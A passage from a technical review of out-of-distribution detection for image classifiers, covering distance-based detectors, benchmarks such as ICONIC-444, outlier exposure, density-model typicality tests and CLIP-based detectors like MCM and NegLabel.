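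4. Where the embeddings do contain a difference, the weight that each direction deserves depends on what the novel inputs are like, which nobody knows in advance.
5. A detector built on distance will therefore make errors that no choice of formula can remove.

Bayes' rule makes the gap between the first two steps precise. Let $p(z)$ be the density of known inputs at the embedding $z$, $q(z)$ the density of novel inputs there, and $\pi$ the novel fraction. Then

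$$P(\text{novel} \mid z) = \frac{\pi\, q(z)}{\pi\, q(z) + (1 - \pi)\, p(z)}$$

A distance is calculated from the known embeddings, so it can reflect $p$ but contains nothing about $q$.

Under the formula, distance is the right tool if novel embeddings are spread evenly over a large region. Then $q(z)$ is constant there, and the probability of novelty depends only on $p(z)$. With one normally distributed known class, ranking inputs by that probability is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. Real objects often violate the assumption of even spread. Dietterich and Guyer found novel objects bunched between the known clusters, and in the experiment with cats, trucks and airplanes, the embeddings of dogs overlapped those of cats.

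Li and colleagues also found that a more accurate description of the known classes can make a worse detector. Using embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance. The fit to the known embeddings kept getting worse, but the AUROC for unseen ImageNet classes kept rising. Bolluyt and Comaniciu, however, used different encoders and found that a Mahalanobis distance over the main directions usually beat the Euclidean distance.

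The first three steps show that distance is indirect evidence of novelty, but they don't show how misleading it is. Li and colleagues' stronger claim, that the whole enterprise is "fundamentally flawed", depends on how large the errors are.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

To measure them, Li and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000), a collection of textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

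For each network and each unfamiliar set, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled "known" or "novel" and tested it on held-out embeddings. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no labelled examples of novel inputs. Where the oracle cannot separate known from novel inputs, they attribute the failure to indistinguishable features.

They then ran principal component analysis on the known and novel embeddings together. This finds the perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC, and attributed the improvement over the full distance to irrelevant features. If $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{PCA}}$ and $A_{\text{linear}}$ are the three AUROCs, the error splits as follows:

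$$1 - A_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{linear}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{full}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{linear}} - A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

If the AUROCs were 0.75, 0.86 and 0.92, for example, the error of 0.25 (1 − 0.75) would consist of 0.08 from indistinguishable features (1 − 0.92), 0.11 from irrelevant features (0.86 − 0.75) and 0.06 from other causes (0.92 − 0.86).

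Keeping the best number of components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both designed to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions using only known data, but they barely improved detection for the ViTs on ImageNet-OOD and sometimes made it worse.

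In the earlier 512-dimensional example, where dogs differed from cats in only one direction, the irrelevant directions made dogs much harder to detect. The Mahalanobis distance over all directions had an AUROC of about 0.55, while distance along that one direction would have an AUROC of 0.93. But distance along the direction that separates dogs from cats would have an AUROC of 0.50 for foxes that differ from cats by the same amount in another direction. An engineer who has only photographs of cats has no way to know which direction to use.

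The same thing happened with real images. For one of the ViTs, Li and colleagues kept the top 32 components from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD combined. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved, but detection of textures and of plants and animals became significantly worse.

However, only part of the 10-point gain reflects ignorance of the novel classes. The procedure kept the highest-variance components and chose only how many to keep, so it also discarded low-variance directions, whose estimates are unreliable. Discarding them can improve detection even without novel examples. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) fitted the components to known training embeddings only, and the Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, which include ResNets. Fitting components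 with and without the novel images on the same networks would separate the two effects.

### Does a linear classifier set the limit?

Li and colleagues describe the linear classifier's error as irreducible for any feature-based method. This would be true if known and novel embeddings had identical distributions, but a linear classifier can also fail when the distributions differ. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with cats near −1, trucks near 1 and dogs near 0. A linear score can only rise or fall along the line, so dogs score above one known class and below the other, and the AUROC is 0.5. By the definition above, indistinguishable features would account for an error of 0.5. But the distance to the nearest class mean is about 0 for cats and trucks and about 1 for dogs, so it separates dogs from the known classes perfectly.

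The best possible score is the ratio $q(z)/p(z)$, which can have any shape. Its logarithm is linear in $z$ when known and novel embeddings both follow normal distributions with the same covariance. A thousand separate classes don't form one normal distribution, so a more flexible classifier trained on the same labelled examples might find differences that a linear one misses.

None of the detectors tested took advantage of this. Across 12 networks, the best of six detectors consistently scored below the linear classifier. The linear classifier's score is therefore a demanding practical target, but not a proven upper limit.

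It also applies only to the embedding just before the final layer. Earlier layers may still hold details that the network later discards, and a detector can use those layers too.

### Larger encoders and combined scores

The 12 networks ranged from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained on 142 million images with DINOv2, which needs no labels. Novel objects became easier to distinguish as encoders got larger, but the improvement was slow. On ImageNet-OOD, even a linear classifier trained on the novel images had an AUROC below 0.95 with the largest encoder, so the error from indistinguishable features was still above 5%.

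Scale did not close the gap between the detectors and the linear classifier either. Much of that gap disappeared when Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance with the best number of components. Large encoders therefore contain much information about novelty that current detectors don't use, because it is mixed with variation that doesn't matter for the task.

These figures may overstate how well large encoders separate unseen classes from known ones. A network trained on images from across the internet has probably seen many objects of the "unseen" classes, even if nobody labelled them, but it will not have seen a type of object that did not exist when it was trained.

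If distance and confidence fail on different images, adding them should help. Li and colleagues tested this by rescaling the Mahalanobis distance and the top probability, then summing them. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. ViM, which also combines the two kinds of information, was no more consistent. Pasarkar and Dieng got a more encouraging result by weighting distances by class probability, so how the two are combined may matter.

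### Near and far novelty on a sorting machine

Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from collections built for other purposes. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) instead photographed objects falling past the camera of an industrial sorting machine, always against the same blue background. The dataset contains 3.1 million images in 444 classes, from varieties of wheat to broken glass.

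The researchers trained classifiers for four tasks: 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of undamaged food. Accuracy on the known classes was between 93% and 96%. They then tested 22 detectors on four kinds of unfamiliar image. "Near" images showed food from outside the task, and "far" images showed non-food such as glass and stones. "Extreme" images came from ordinary photograph collections, and "synthetic" images were computer-generated patterns such as noise and blank colour.

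The table gives each detector's FPR95 in percent, averaged over the four tasks, two network designs and three training runs.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| OpenMax | 44.1 | 36.4 | 20.1 | 27.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 45.3 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
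| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| Maximum logit | 59.1 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| Top probability | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |

GRAM, which clearly performed best, measures how strongly features within a layer occur together and checks whether the pattern is normal for the training data. It does this for several layers, not only the last. Its success fits the idea that earlier layers keep useful details, but it may also come from the statistics GRAM uses, which differ from those of the other detectors.

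Top probability accepted 57% of the ordinary photographs as known classes, even though they look nothing like a falling almond. Relative Mahalanobis did slightly better than plain Mahalanobis on new classes that resemble known ones, and worse on everything else. This may be because it subtracts the distance to the overall mean. An image far from everything is far from both the known classes and that mean, so the two distances partly cancel.

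Some detectors have settings to tune, and Krumpl and colleagues tuned them with six non-food classes that they then left out of the test. Someone using these detectors in practice may have no such examples. GRAM, ViM and the two Mahalanobis detectors had nothing to tune, so the tuning doesn't explain their results.

A sorting machine that throws away 5% of good food is too wasteful for most factories. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report the miss rate when the detector accepts 99% of known inputs. At that threshold, GRAM missed 55% of near novelty and 37% of far novelty. A detector can miss many new objects even when its AUROC is high. ViM had an AUROC of 0.936 on far novelty, but it missed 32% of those objects when accepting 95% of known inputs and 57% when accepting 99%.

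The labels "near" and "far" are based on what the objects are, and they only roughly predict how hard the objects are to detect. On the almond task with a ResNet-18, GRAM missed 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts, which resemble some almond products. But it also missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which a person would notice at once. Krumpl and colleagues attribute many of the errors to similar texture or overall shape. This explains the glass shards, which the network placed near almond shells, but they consider the errors on wood pellets and cigarette butts largely unexplained.

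Prior training on other images changed the results more than the choice between most detectors did. Krumpl and colleagues trained a small network, ConvNeXt-P, on the almond task twice, once from scratch and once starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | Near, from scratch | Near, ImageNet first | Far, from scratch | Far, ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
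| GRAM | 35.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 40.2 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 61.8 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 45.2 |
| ViM | 84.1 | 30.7 | 86.7 | 31.1 |
| Top probability | 83.5 | 59.5 | 84.1 | 56.4 |

This is expected if missing features cause many of the errors, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes require a much wider range of features than seven almond classes. GRAM did not benefit, and it became worse at detecting far novelty.

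Model size alone had no consistent effect. ViM missed 23% of near novelty with the medium-sized ConvNeXt-T and 53% with ViT-B/16, which has three times as many parameters. Both models had been pretrained on large subsets of the full ImageNet collection.

Detectors based on CLIP, which matches images with text, did badly on the same task. The simplest, MCM, compares each image with written class names, and it missed 96% of near and 99% of far novelty. Its AUROC on ordinary photographs was 0.23, so in about three out of four comparisons it rated the photograph as more familiar than the almond. CLIP labelled only 20% of the almond images correctly, where guessing would give about 14%. Accuracy rose to 35% after Krumpl and colleagues improved the descriptions. Another detector, GalLop, learned from a few almond images and reached 78% accuracy, but it still missed 90% of near novelty.

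Krumpl and colleagues point out that images from sorting machines are rare on the web, so even the almonds are unlike most of CLIP's training images. This makes the test hard for CLIP, and the results are weak evidence of how such detectors perform on everyday photographs. They do show that CLIP should not be used as a universal detector without checking that it recognises the known classes.

### The best detector depends on the network

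On the sorting-machine images, distance-based detectors beat logit-based ones for both near and far novelty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a different pattern when they compared 22 scores on smaller image collections. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT. They sorted the unfamiliar images (scenes, house numbers and textures) into near, middle and far groups by the distances between CLIP embeddings. "Near" therefore means nearest among these collections and doesn't include the closely related species or products that other studies use.

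Small differences in average performance can arise by chance, so they used statistical tests on the rankings to find groups of scores indistinguishable from the best. The table lists the scores that appeared in these groups most consistently.

| Novelty | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, maximum logit | no consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
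| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares the direction of an embedding with the directions of the class means. fDBD measures the embedding's distance from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training examples. Reconstruction error and the residual both measure how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the known data. pNML is a score based on the classifier's output.

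For VGG-13, logits were best at detecting near novelty, and measures of position were best at detecting far novelty. This agrees with the ImageNet results of Pasarkar and Dieng, where top probability did better than nearest-neighbour distance on the hardest classes but much worse on textures. For the ViT, logits had no such advantage.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse, which also tends to align the class means with the classifier's weight vectors. The mismatch between means and weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the fine-tuned ViTs. Comparing a new embedding with the class means is informative when the known embeddings cluster tightly around them. Otherwise, checking whether the new embedding falls outside the region that known data occupy seems to work better. This is a correlation, and the two groups of networks also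 differ in design and prior training.

They then tried to use measurements of collapse on a network's training data to predict which detectors would suit it. They fitted the prediction rule to the VGG-13 results and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it shortlisted about 8 of the 22 scores for each network. They measured how far the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. On average, this shortfall was smaller than that of CTM, the strongest single choice, by 55% for near novelty and 80% for far novelty.

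That comparison overstates the shortlist's benefit because it sets the best of eight scores against a single score, and a user wouldn't know which of the eight to pick. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reductions were 36% for near novelty and 65% for far novelty. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. So the method may help someone choosing among closely related convolutional networks, but there is no good reason yet to use it elsewhere.

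Krumpl and colleagues also found that detector rankings from one dataset don't carry over to another. On ImageNet, the best detectors in published comparisons were ASH, SCALE and ReAct, which clip or rescale a network's activations before computing the logits. On the sorting-machine images, these methods did much worse than GRAM, ViM and nearest neighbours, probably because the uniform photographs produce tighter clusters. The ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them was 3.67 for the 324 foods and 1.31 for ImageNet, though part of this difference may come from the networks used, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. On the 324-class task, the clipping methods began to overtake the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM, which suggests that the number of classes also matters.

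The best detector can depend on how a network was trained, even when the network design and known classes stay the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an earlier study in which Krumpl and co-workers compared detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. No detector was best for all of them. Average AUROC rose with accuracy at first, then fell slightly for training recipes that gain accuracy by blending images. This fall is an exception to Vaze and colleagues' rule that a better classifier is a better detector.

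### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

All these comparisons assume that novelty is easier to detect the less it looks like the known data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Harry Anthony and co-authors found the reverse for some small objects and marks. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant using photographs free of ink, then tested them on photographs with pen marks on the skin. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink.

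The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Other differences between the red-ink and black-ink photographs might have caused the effect, so the researchers also ran controlled tests. In one, they digitally recoloured the colour charts in some lesion photographs, changing nothing else, and most detectors still did worse on colours unlike a lesion's. In another, they trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell by 6.3% on average as the squares went from bright to dark. When they darkened the hearts in all the X-rays and retrained the networks, the pattern reversed, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the squares went from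 dark to bright. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the network has learned to look for.

Across 40 detectors, the average drop on the real lesion photographs was 7.1 percentage points for those that use a network's internal features and 1.5 points for those based mainly on its output. The detectors that did best on similar colours tended to lose the most on dissimilar ones, so a larger drop doesn't make a detector worse overall.

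The researchers' explanation is an example of the weighting problem described above. Skin and lesions vary a lot in colour, so colour differences tend to fall in directions where the known embeddings already vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so it gives a large change of colour little weight. In one layer of a ResNet-18, directions with more variance were better at separating similar from dissimilar ink, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. To find those directions, however, the researchers needed labelled examples of coloured objects that were not in the training data. They used the colour charts and then tested on ink, so the correction carried over to a different kind of mark. But a user who doesn't suspect colour would not know to make it.

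Increasing the colour variation in the training images was less reliable. It helped some detectors and harmed others, and strong variation lowered accuracy on ordinary lesions by 5.5 points.

Most of these tests change the conditions rather than introduce unseen classes, since a lesion with ink beside it is still benign or malignant. The exceptions are two sets of factory photographs, of pills and metal nuts, in which ink was a type of defect absent from training. On pills, nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 0.93 for ink of a similar colour to 0.86 for ink of a dissimilar colour. On metal nuts, it fell from 0.71 to 0.37. These figures are very rough because only 18 pill photographs and 16 nut photographs had ink.

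Accuracy on the lesions fell by about 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 points with black, so a detector can't reasonably ignore these inks. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink. The correlation is imprecise because so few colours were tested, but it doesn't support using distance to estimate the risk of a wrong label.

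People can also defeat these detectors on purpose, by altering an image slightly until its embedding lands among those of a known class.

### Test images that contain known classes

Some apparent failures are errors in the benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues describe two kinds of contamination in the image sets commonly used to test ImageNet detectors. In one, a supposedly novel category overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In the other, a known object happens to appear in the picture, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image as familiar.

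Suppose 10% of the "novel" images really show known classes, and a perfect detector scores them just like other known images. Its FPR95 would be 9.5% and its AUROC 0.95, even though it made no mistakes on the genuinely novel images. This contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, which matters most when comparing the best ones.

Researchers have made two cleaner test sets in response. NINCO has only 5,879 hand-inspected images in 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, but its images come from the full ImageNet collection, which many modern networks have trained on. Testing those networks on it can therefore overstate how well they detect unseen classes.

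The sorting-machine images avoid both problems for networks trained from scratch. People who had not collected or cleaned the data checked the labels by examining 144 images from each of the 444 classes. They found 25 unexpected objects in nearly 64,000 images, or about 0.04%. The wheat varieties look too much alike to be checked this way, so their labels depend on the quality controls of the suppliers and plant breeders.

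## Detectors built on example outliers, density models or class names

The detectors described so far use only photographs of the known classes, so they have no information about where novel inputs will fall. An engineer can add such information by training the classifier on photographs of other objects as well, or by using a model that has learned the names of many more objects. A density model learns to describe the photographs of known classes in full, including details that a classifier doesn't need, but it adds no information about novel inputs.

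### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, trains the classifier on a second collection of photographs that show none of the known classes. The network learns to label the known photographs as usual, and to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for the outliers. With $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

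where $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Suppose a network for cats, trucks and airplanes gives a photograph of a bicycle the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The outlier term is then 2.40. Its lowest possible value is 1.10, when each class gets one third, so training lowers the network's confidence on bicycles.

The alternative is to give the outliers their own label, "other", with its own logit. The classifier then no longer has to assign every input to a known class, and the probability of "other" serves as the novelty score.

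With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both methods learn the same ratio. Let $p(x)$ be the density of known photographs and $o(x)$ the density of training outliers. The probability of "other" approaches

$$\frac{\alpha\, o(x)}{p(x) + \alpha\, o(x)}$$

Outlier exposure moves the probability of each known class towards $1/K$ by exactly this fraction. The formula is Bayes' rule from the previous section, with the training outliers in place of the novel inputs. How well either method detects dogs therefore depends on how well the outliers represent dogs. The methods differ on an image of a cat sitting on a truck, which lowers the top probability but needn't raise the probability of "other".

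Li and colleagues tested the extra class when the training outliers were a poor match for the novel inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A network can use fur to separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, but hamsters also have fur.

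Two outlier classes are a harsh test, and researchers normally use hundreds. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on standard benchmarks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet-597, a set of ImageNet pictures that shares no classes with the known data or the test sets. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, they came from the other 800. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and the last column is the paper's own method.

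| Known classes | Novelty | Top probability, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Extra class | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 22.6 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 33.1 |

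Outlier exposure cut the miss rate for near novelty by more than 20 points on both CIFAR datasets. One of the two near test sets for CIFAR is Tiny ImageNet, which is separate from the outliers but also drawn from ImageNet, so the network may partly have learned to recognise the collection. On ImageNet-200 the gain was about two points, even though one near test set comes from the same wider ImageNet collection as the outliers. A shared source is therefore not enough to produce a large gain. For far novelty on ImageNet-200, T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, had an FPR95 of 25.3%, lower than every outlier method in the table.

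### Softer labels, and the cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are the wrong target for an outlier. A school bus is more like a truck than like a cat, and equal targets train the network to erase that difference. AOE divides the network's own logits for the outlier by a temperature and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. If the logits are 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, a temperature of 4 changes the probabilities from 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.543, 0.257 and 0.200. Truck is still the most probable class, but by a much smaller margin. Training also adjusts the temperature, between 1 and 10, with a loss term that pushes the softened probabilities towards equal values.

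The gains over ordinary outlier exposure are small for near novelty, between 0.6 and 2.4 points. The paper's abstract gives somewhat larger gains in places because each of its figures comes from the better of two training variants, while the table above uses one variant throughout. Much of the benefit doesn't require a learned temperature. With a fixed temperature of 4.5, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 18.7% for near novelty and 11.4% for far novelty, and the remaining difference from AOE is close to the variation between training runs.

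Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, then tested it on known classes under changed conditions, including fog, blur and noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10%. It trains the network to give less confident predictions for a wide range of images that don't look like its training data, and a foggy image of a cat looks less like the cats in that data.

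Some of this loss may come from the choice of outliers. Two of the three test collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain images from ImageNet, which also supplied the outliers. The network may have learned to treat anything that looks like an ImageNet picture as an outlier, even when it shows a known class such as a cat. That wouldn't explain a loss on the third collection, which consists of altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

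The two studies disagree about how much accuracy falls on ordinary photographs of known classes. Li and colleagues report a significant loss on these photographs too, while Wan and colleagues found a drop from 95.1% to 94.6% with the same kind of network and the same outliers. The result under changed conditions matters more for an outdoor camera, and the figures from Wan and colleagues don't cover those conditions.

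### Synthetic placeholders

An engineer without suitable outliers can make artificial ones. Some methods use a generative network to draw images that lie between the known classes. Zhou and colleagues found a cheaper way, which blends two known photographs inside the classifier:

1. Take two training photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a truck, and run each through the first part of the network to get $h(x_i)$ and $h(x_j)$.
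2. Blend them, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde h = \lambda\, h(x_i) + (1 - \lambda)\, h(x_j)$$

3. Run the blend through the rest of the network and train the classifier to label it "other".

Blending the pixels instead could produce an image close to a third known class, and training on it as "other" would make the classifier worse at recognizing that class. The blends use photographs already in the current training batch, so they add little computation.

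Zhou and colleagues also train the extra logit on real photographs of known classes. For a photograph of a cat, a second loss term removes the "cat" logit and trains the network to score "other" above the remaining classes, such as truck and airplane. The intended result is that "cat" has the highest logit and "other" the second highest. If a new object then gets a lower "cat" logit than real cats do, "other" can become the highest. The extra logit thus acts as a threshold that varies with each photograph. A single fixed threshold is hard to choose because the right value depends on which classes turn out to be new. The method can also use several extra logits and take the highest, since "other" may cover many unrelated kinds of object.

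Dietterich and Guyer found that most novel objects had embeddings between the known clusters, which supports putting the placeholders there. But a placeholder made by blending a cat and a truck contains no information about the shape of a dog's muzzle, so it can't teach the encoder to separate dogs from cats. It may also resemble a real cat on a truck, which the classifier would then wrongly reject.

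A related method, MixOE, blends known photographs with real outliers. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, its FPR95 for near novelty on CIFAR-10 was 51.5%, slightly worse than top probability without any outliers. This is only weak evidence against the placeholders, because the figure varied a lot between training runs and MixOE blends different material.

### Why a likely photograph can be unfamiliar

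A density model learns the distribution of the known photographs without using their labels. One popular type, the normalizing flow, passes an image through a series of reversible steps $g$ that turn the known photographs into random noise with a simple distribution $p_Z$. The likelihood of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(g(x)\big) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

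where the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. The obvious novelty score is $-\log p(x)$, so that unlikely images count as novel.

This score can fail badly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a flow model called Glow that, after training on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training photographs. Yet random samples from such a model never included anything like a house number. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave its highest likelihood to an all-black image, which it never produced either.

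Both facts can be true because likelihood here is a density, and the probability of a region is its density times its volume. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-sized image vary independently around mid-grey, each with a normal distribution, the all-grey image has the highest density. But random samples lie about 55 standard deviations from it ($\sqrt{3072}$), because there is vastly more volume at that distance than near the centre. The log-likelihood of the all-grey image is about 1,536 higher than that of a typical sample, while the standard deviation among samples is only about 39.

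Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed testing for typicality. An input is typical if its log-likelihood is close to the average for known inputs, so the detector flags inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high or low. They built the test mainly for batches, but it also works on single inputs and correctly flags the all-grey image in the example.

The typicality test is still easy to fool. If every number in the grey image is made one standard deviation brighter, the result is still a flat grey image, but it lies 55 standard deviations from the centre, so its likelihood is typical. A test of average brightness would catch this new image, because the averages of real samples vary by only 0.018 standard deviations, but it would pass the original grey image. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge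 that their test can miss novel data whose typical set lies inside that of the known data, and that its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

Density also depends on how an engineer represents the data. For example, if known inputs are single numbers with a normal distribution, each number can be replaced with the share of known inputs below it. This loses no information, but the new numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every input has the same density and the density score can't flag any of them as novel. The ratio of novel to known density, which determines how likely an input is to be novel, doesn't change.

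### The best-fitting model is not always the best detector

Li and colleagues give a simple case in which a density model that fits the known data worse is better at detecting novel inputs. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0, 1)$, and novel inputs follow $N(2, 1)$. The density model is $N(\mu, 1)$, and inputs further from $\mu$ count as more novel.

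The model fits the known data perfectly when $\mu = 0$. A novel input $a$ outscores a known input $b$ when $|a| > |b|$, which happens when $a - b$ and $a + b$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each has mean 2 and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\sqrt 2)^2 + \big(1 - \Phi(\sqrt 2)\big)^2 = 0.855$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The model loses accuracy because it treats inputs far to the left as novel, when all the novelty lies to the right. Moving $\mu$ to the left fixes this. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the score simply ranks inputs from left to right and the AUROC rises to $\Phi(\sqrt 2) = 0.921$, although the model no longer describes the known data at all.

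The last column of the table repeats the calculation for novel inputs that follow $N(-2, 1)$.

| Model's mean | AUROC, novelty at 2 | AUROC, novelty at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The bad model is better only if novelty comes from the right. Someone who doesn't know the direction has no reason to move the mean either way, and of the three models, only the accurate one works in both cases. The example proves that a perfect density model can be a poor detector for a particular kind of novelty, but it is a weaker argument against using density when nothing is known about what kind of novelty will appear.

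Experiments with images give stronger evidence against using density models to detect novelty. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested whether they could detect CIFAR-10 images. As the flows assigned higher likelihoods to faces they hadn't trained on, detection didn't improve steadily and eventually got worse. A much newer model, the Diffusion Transformer, learns to remove noise from images. Trained on ImageNet, it detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed completely on textures. It could often restore noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them, so novel images didn't reliably produce large restoration errors.

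A density model's scores also depend on the level of detail it captures. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model that captures breeds perfectly would assign every dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat's, although both species are known.

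*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) uses flows to detect changed imaging conditions, such as sensor noise or blur. Flows suit this task because they tend to model relations between neighbouring pixels better than the objects in the picture. The detector separates an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, then models the detail given the blurred version. Sensor noise and blur change the relation between the two even when the object is familiar. If the detector was trained on cats, a dog photographed with the same camera may not change that relation, so the detector could miss it.

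### Comparing a photograph with words

CLIP and similar vision-language models have one encoder for images and another for text. During training on 400 million captioned images from the web, CLIP learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. To classify images without further training on the known classes, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose phrase has the most similar embedding.

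The simplest CLIP detector, MCM, applies softmax to these similarities and flags a photograph if the top probability is low. NegLabel, published in 2024, adds a list of negative labels, words from a large dictionary that are far in meaning from the known classes. If $h$ is the image embedding, $t_i$ are the embeddings of the $K$ known labels and $n_j$ those of the $M$ negative ones, the share of the match that goes to known labels is

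$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\, t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,\, n_j)/\tau}}$$

and the novelty score is $1 - S(x)$. Suppose a dog has similarities of 0.25 to "cat", 0.18 to "truck" and 0.15 to "airplane", and $\tau$ is 0.01. If "teapot" is the only negative label, with a similarity of 0.15, known labels get over 99.9% of the match and the dog passes as a cat. Adding "wolf", with a similarity of 0.27, cuts their share to 12%. The list doesn't have to contain "dog", as long as some word on it fits better than "cat".

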